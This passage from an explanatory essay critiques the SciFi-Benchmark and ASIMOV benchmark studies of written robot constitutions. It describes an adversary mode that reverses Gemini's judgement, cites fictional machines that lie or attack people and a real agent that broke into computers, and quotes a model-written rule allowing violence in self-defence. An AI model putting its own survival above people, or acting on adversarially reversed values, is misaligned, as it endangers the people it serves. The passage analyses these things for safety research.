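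Sermanet and colleagues give two different figures, both correct, for how much their best constitution helps against an adversary. The abstract reports a rise from 23.3% to 92.3%, which covers the adversary mode alone. The list of contributions reports a rise from 51.3% to 91.9%, which averages the two modes. For Gemini without rules, for example, the average of 79.4% and 23.3% is about 51.3%.

### What the scores compare

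The 21.2% for machines in fiction and the 79.4% for Gemini measure different things, so they don't show that Gemini behaved almost four times as well. The 21.2% is based on what the machines did, one act at a time, while the 79.4% is how often Gemini judged a listed answer as people did. Random guessing would score about 50% on the second measure.

The first figure also rests on very few acts. If each of the 51 questions supplies at most one act, the only fraction that rounds to 21.2% is 7 out of 33. Those acts come from works that people remember largely because a machine does something terrible in them. A machine that does as it is told gives a writer little to build a plot on, and the researchers acknowledge that stories have to be interesting enough to sell.

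Several other limits make the test easier than it looks. The model worked from memory, so some questions are wrong. In *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks people because it sees them as a threat to itself, but in the question it wants to save the planet. Using only questions with unanimous answers leaves out those that people found difficult. Gemini may also have recognised the stories, even without the names.

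Part of the gain from written rules comes from the wording of the question. Gemini had to decide whether an answer was desirable when it had no rules. With rules, it only had to decide whether the answer violated them, which is usually simpler. The rise from 79.4% to 95.8% therefore exaggerates what the rules contribute.

Most importantly, Gemini didn't have to do anything. Herbie could have passed a written test on honesty, since he knew he was lying. The agent that attacked Hugging Face might have passed one on breaking into other people's computers.

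For *SciFi-Benchmark*, researchers had a language model label the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. The most common reason was a misinterpreted directive, at 14.8%, while conflicting goals, Speedy's problem, accounted for 11.9%. The researchers argue that plots about misinterpreted directives no longer fit real machines, because a model with broad abilities will also have the common sense to understand what people mean. Their example is a thought experiment, made famous by Bostrom, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Gemini rejected that plan, even when the researchers tried to trick it into agreeing.

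Gemini's answers count against the idea that a clever machine would misunderstand an instruction about paperclips. But Bostrom's own thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so a machine that understood exactly what people meant could still pursue something else.

### The Three Laws, with amendments

A revised version of Asimov's Three Laws scored highest, at 95.8%. The researchers asked Gemini to list ethical problems in each law and rewrite it to remove them. The revised laws did better than the originals by nine answers out of 189.

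In adversary mode, the revision reduced agreement from 70.9% to 45.0%. Revising a version with four laws also reduced agreement. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules resist an adversary better than general ones because a model can apply them without any idea of good and bad. A robot told to stay inside a fence can see whether it has crossed the fence, even if somebody has persuaded it that evil is good. Perhaps the amendments to the Three Laws added qualifications that require moral judgement, and a model with its values reversed applied them backwards.

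These results bear on the choice between rules and character. Under normal conditions, the single line about humanity did exactly as well as Asimov's original laws, so a model with decent judgement seems to need little guidance on easy questions. Once somebody had reversed that judgement, the single line stopped working, but the 128 detailed rules still worked. Those rules run to 309,457 characters, about as long as a short novel, and the researchers call this too long for people to read and check easily. Even a short rule can have a flaw its maker misses, as Sledge did with a directive that fitted on a sign in a window.

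### Chainsaws and wet floors

Real robots will face everyday situations more often than mutinies, so the researchers also built a test called the ASIMOV benchmark, which includes the science fiction questions but draws mostly on ordinary life. One part starts from photographs taken in homes and offices. A model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and another program adds it to the picture. The first model then writes orders that a robot might receive there. Another part uses hospital injury reports for questions about situations such as slicing carrots without a guard or leaving a freshly mopped corridor without a warning sign.

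Some of these cases are small conflicts between Asimov's first two laws. For example, someone orders a recycling robot to ignore the curious child beside it and crush the rubbish. In other cases, whether an action is appropriate depends on the situation. Picking up a chainsaw may suit a robot that is demolishing a wooden structure, but not a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

The humanoids would do badly on this test, despite their concern for safety. The test includes desirable orders, such as putting out the "Wet Floor" sign, as well as dangerous ones, and a robot that objected to everything would get the desirable ones wrong.

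Sermanet and colleagues report a top score of 84.3%, using rules generated from everyday scenes and injuries. Constitutions drawn from science fiction scored nearly as high as the best of these rules. The full collection has nearly three million instructions, but people have supplied only 1,140 labels.

In 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of building Asimov's laws into robots, arguing that nobody could program laws written in English. Engineers can now put the English text into a model's instructions. In one example, a robot chef receives an order to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini objects, cites the rule about fire hazards and proposes turning the stove off first. It can apply the text, which is more than the roboticists expected, though the adversary mode shows that it can also stop applying it.

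### Do the stories rub off?

*SciFi-Benchmark* was possible only because Gemini had learned so many stories about AI from its training text. This raises the worry that a model may also learn to behave like the machines in them, as Helen O'Loy learned to love from television romances.

Gemini's scores are somewhat reassuring, because it could describe what HAL did and still condemn it. In adversary mode, without written rules, its agreement with people fell to 23.3%, close to the 21.2% of the fictional machines. Simply reversing its answers could explain this. A model that agrees with people 79.4% of the time would agree with them 20.6% of the time if it reversed every answer, so the similarity doesn't show that Gemini was like HAL all along.

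Neither score measures what the stories themselves contribute. To measure that, researchers have to train the same model twice, once with text about dangerous AI and once without it, and compare how the two versions behave when given tasks. Asking a trained model for its opinion of Skynet can't separate the effect of the stories from that of the rest of its training data.

The rules that Gemini wrote show the influence of the fiction. From *R.U.R.* it drew the rule "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Asimov's robots may never put their own survival above a person's safety, but this rule would allow it. The researchers attribute this to the source material, since science fiction is so often about a fight between two sides. When they had Gemini look for problems in the rule, it found the loophole and rewrote the rule to forbid self-defence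 that puts a person at risk.
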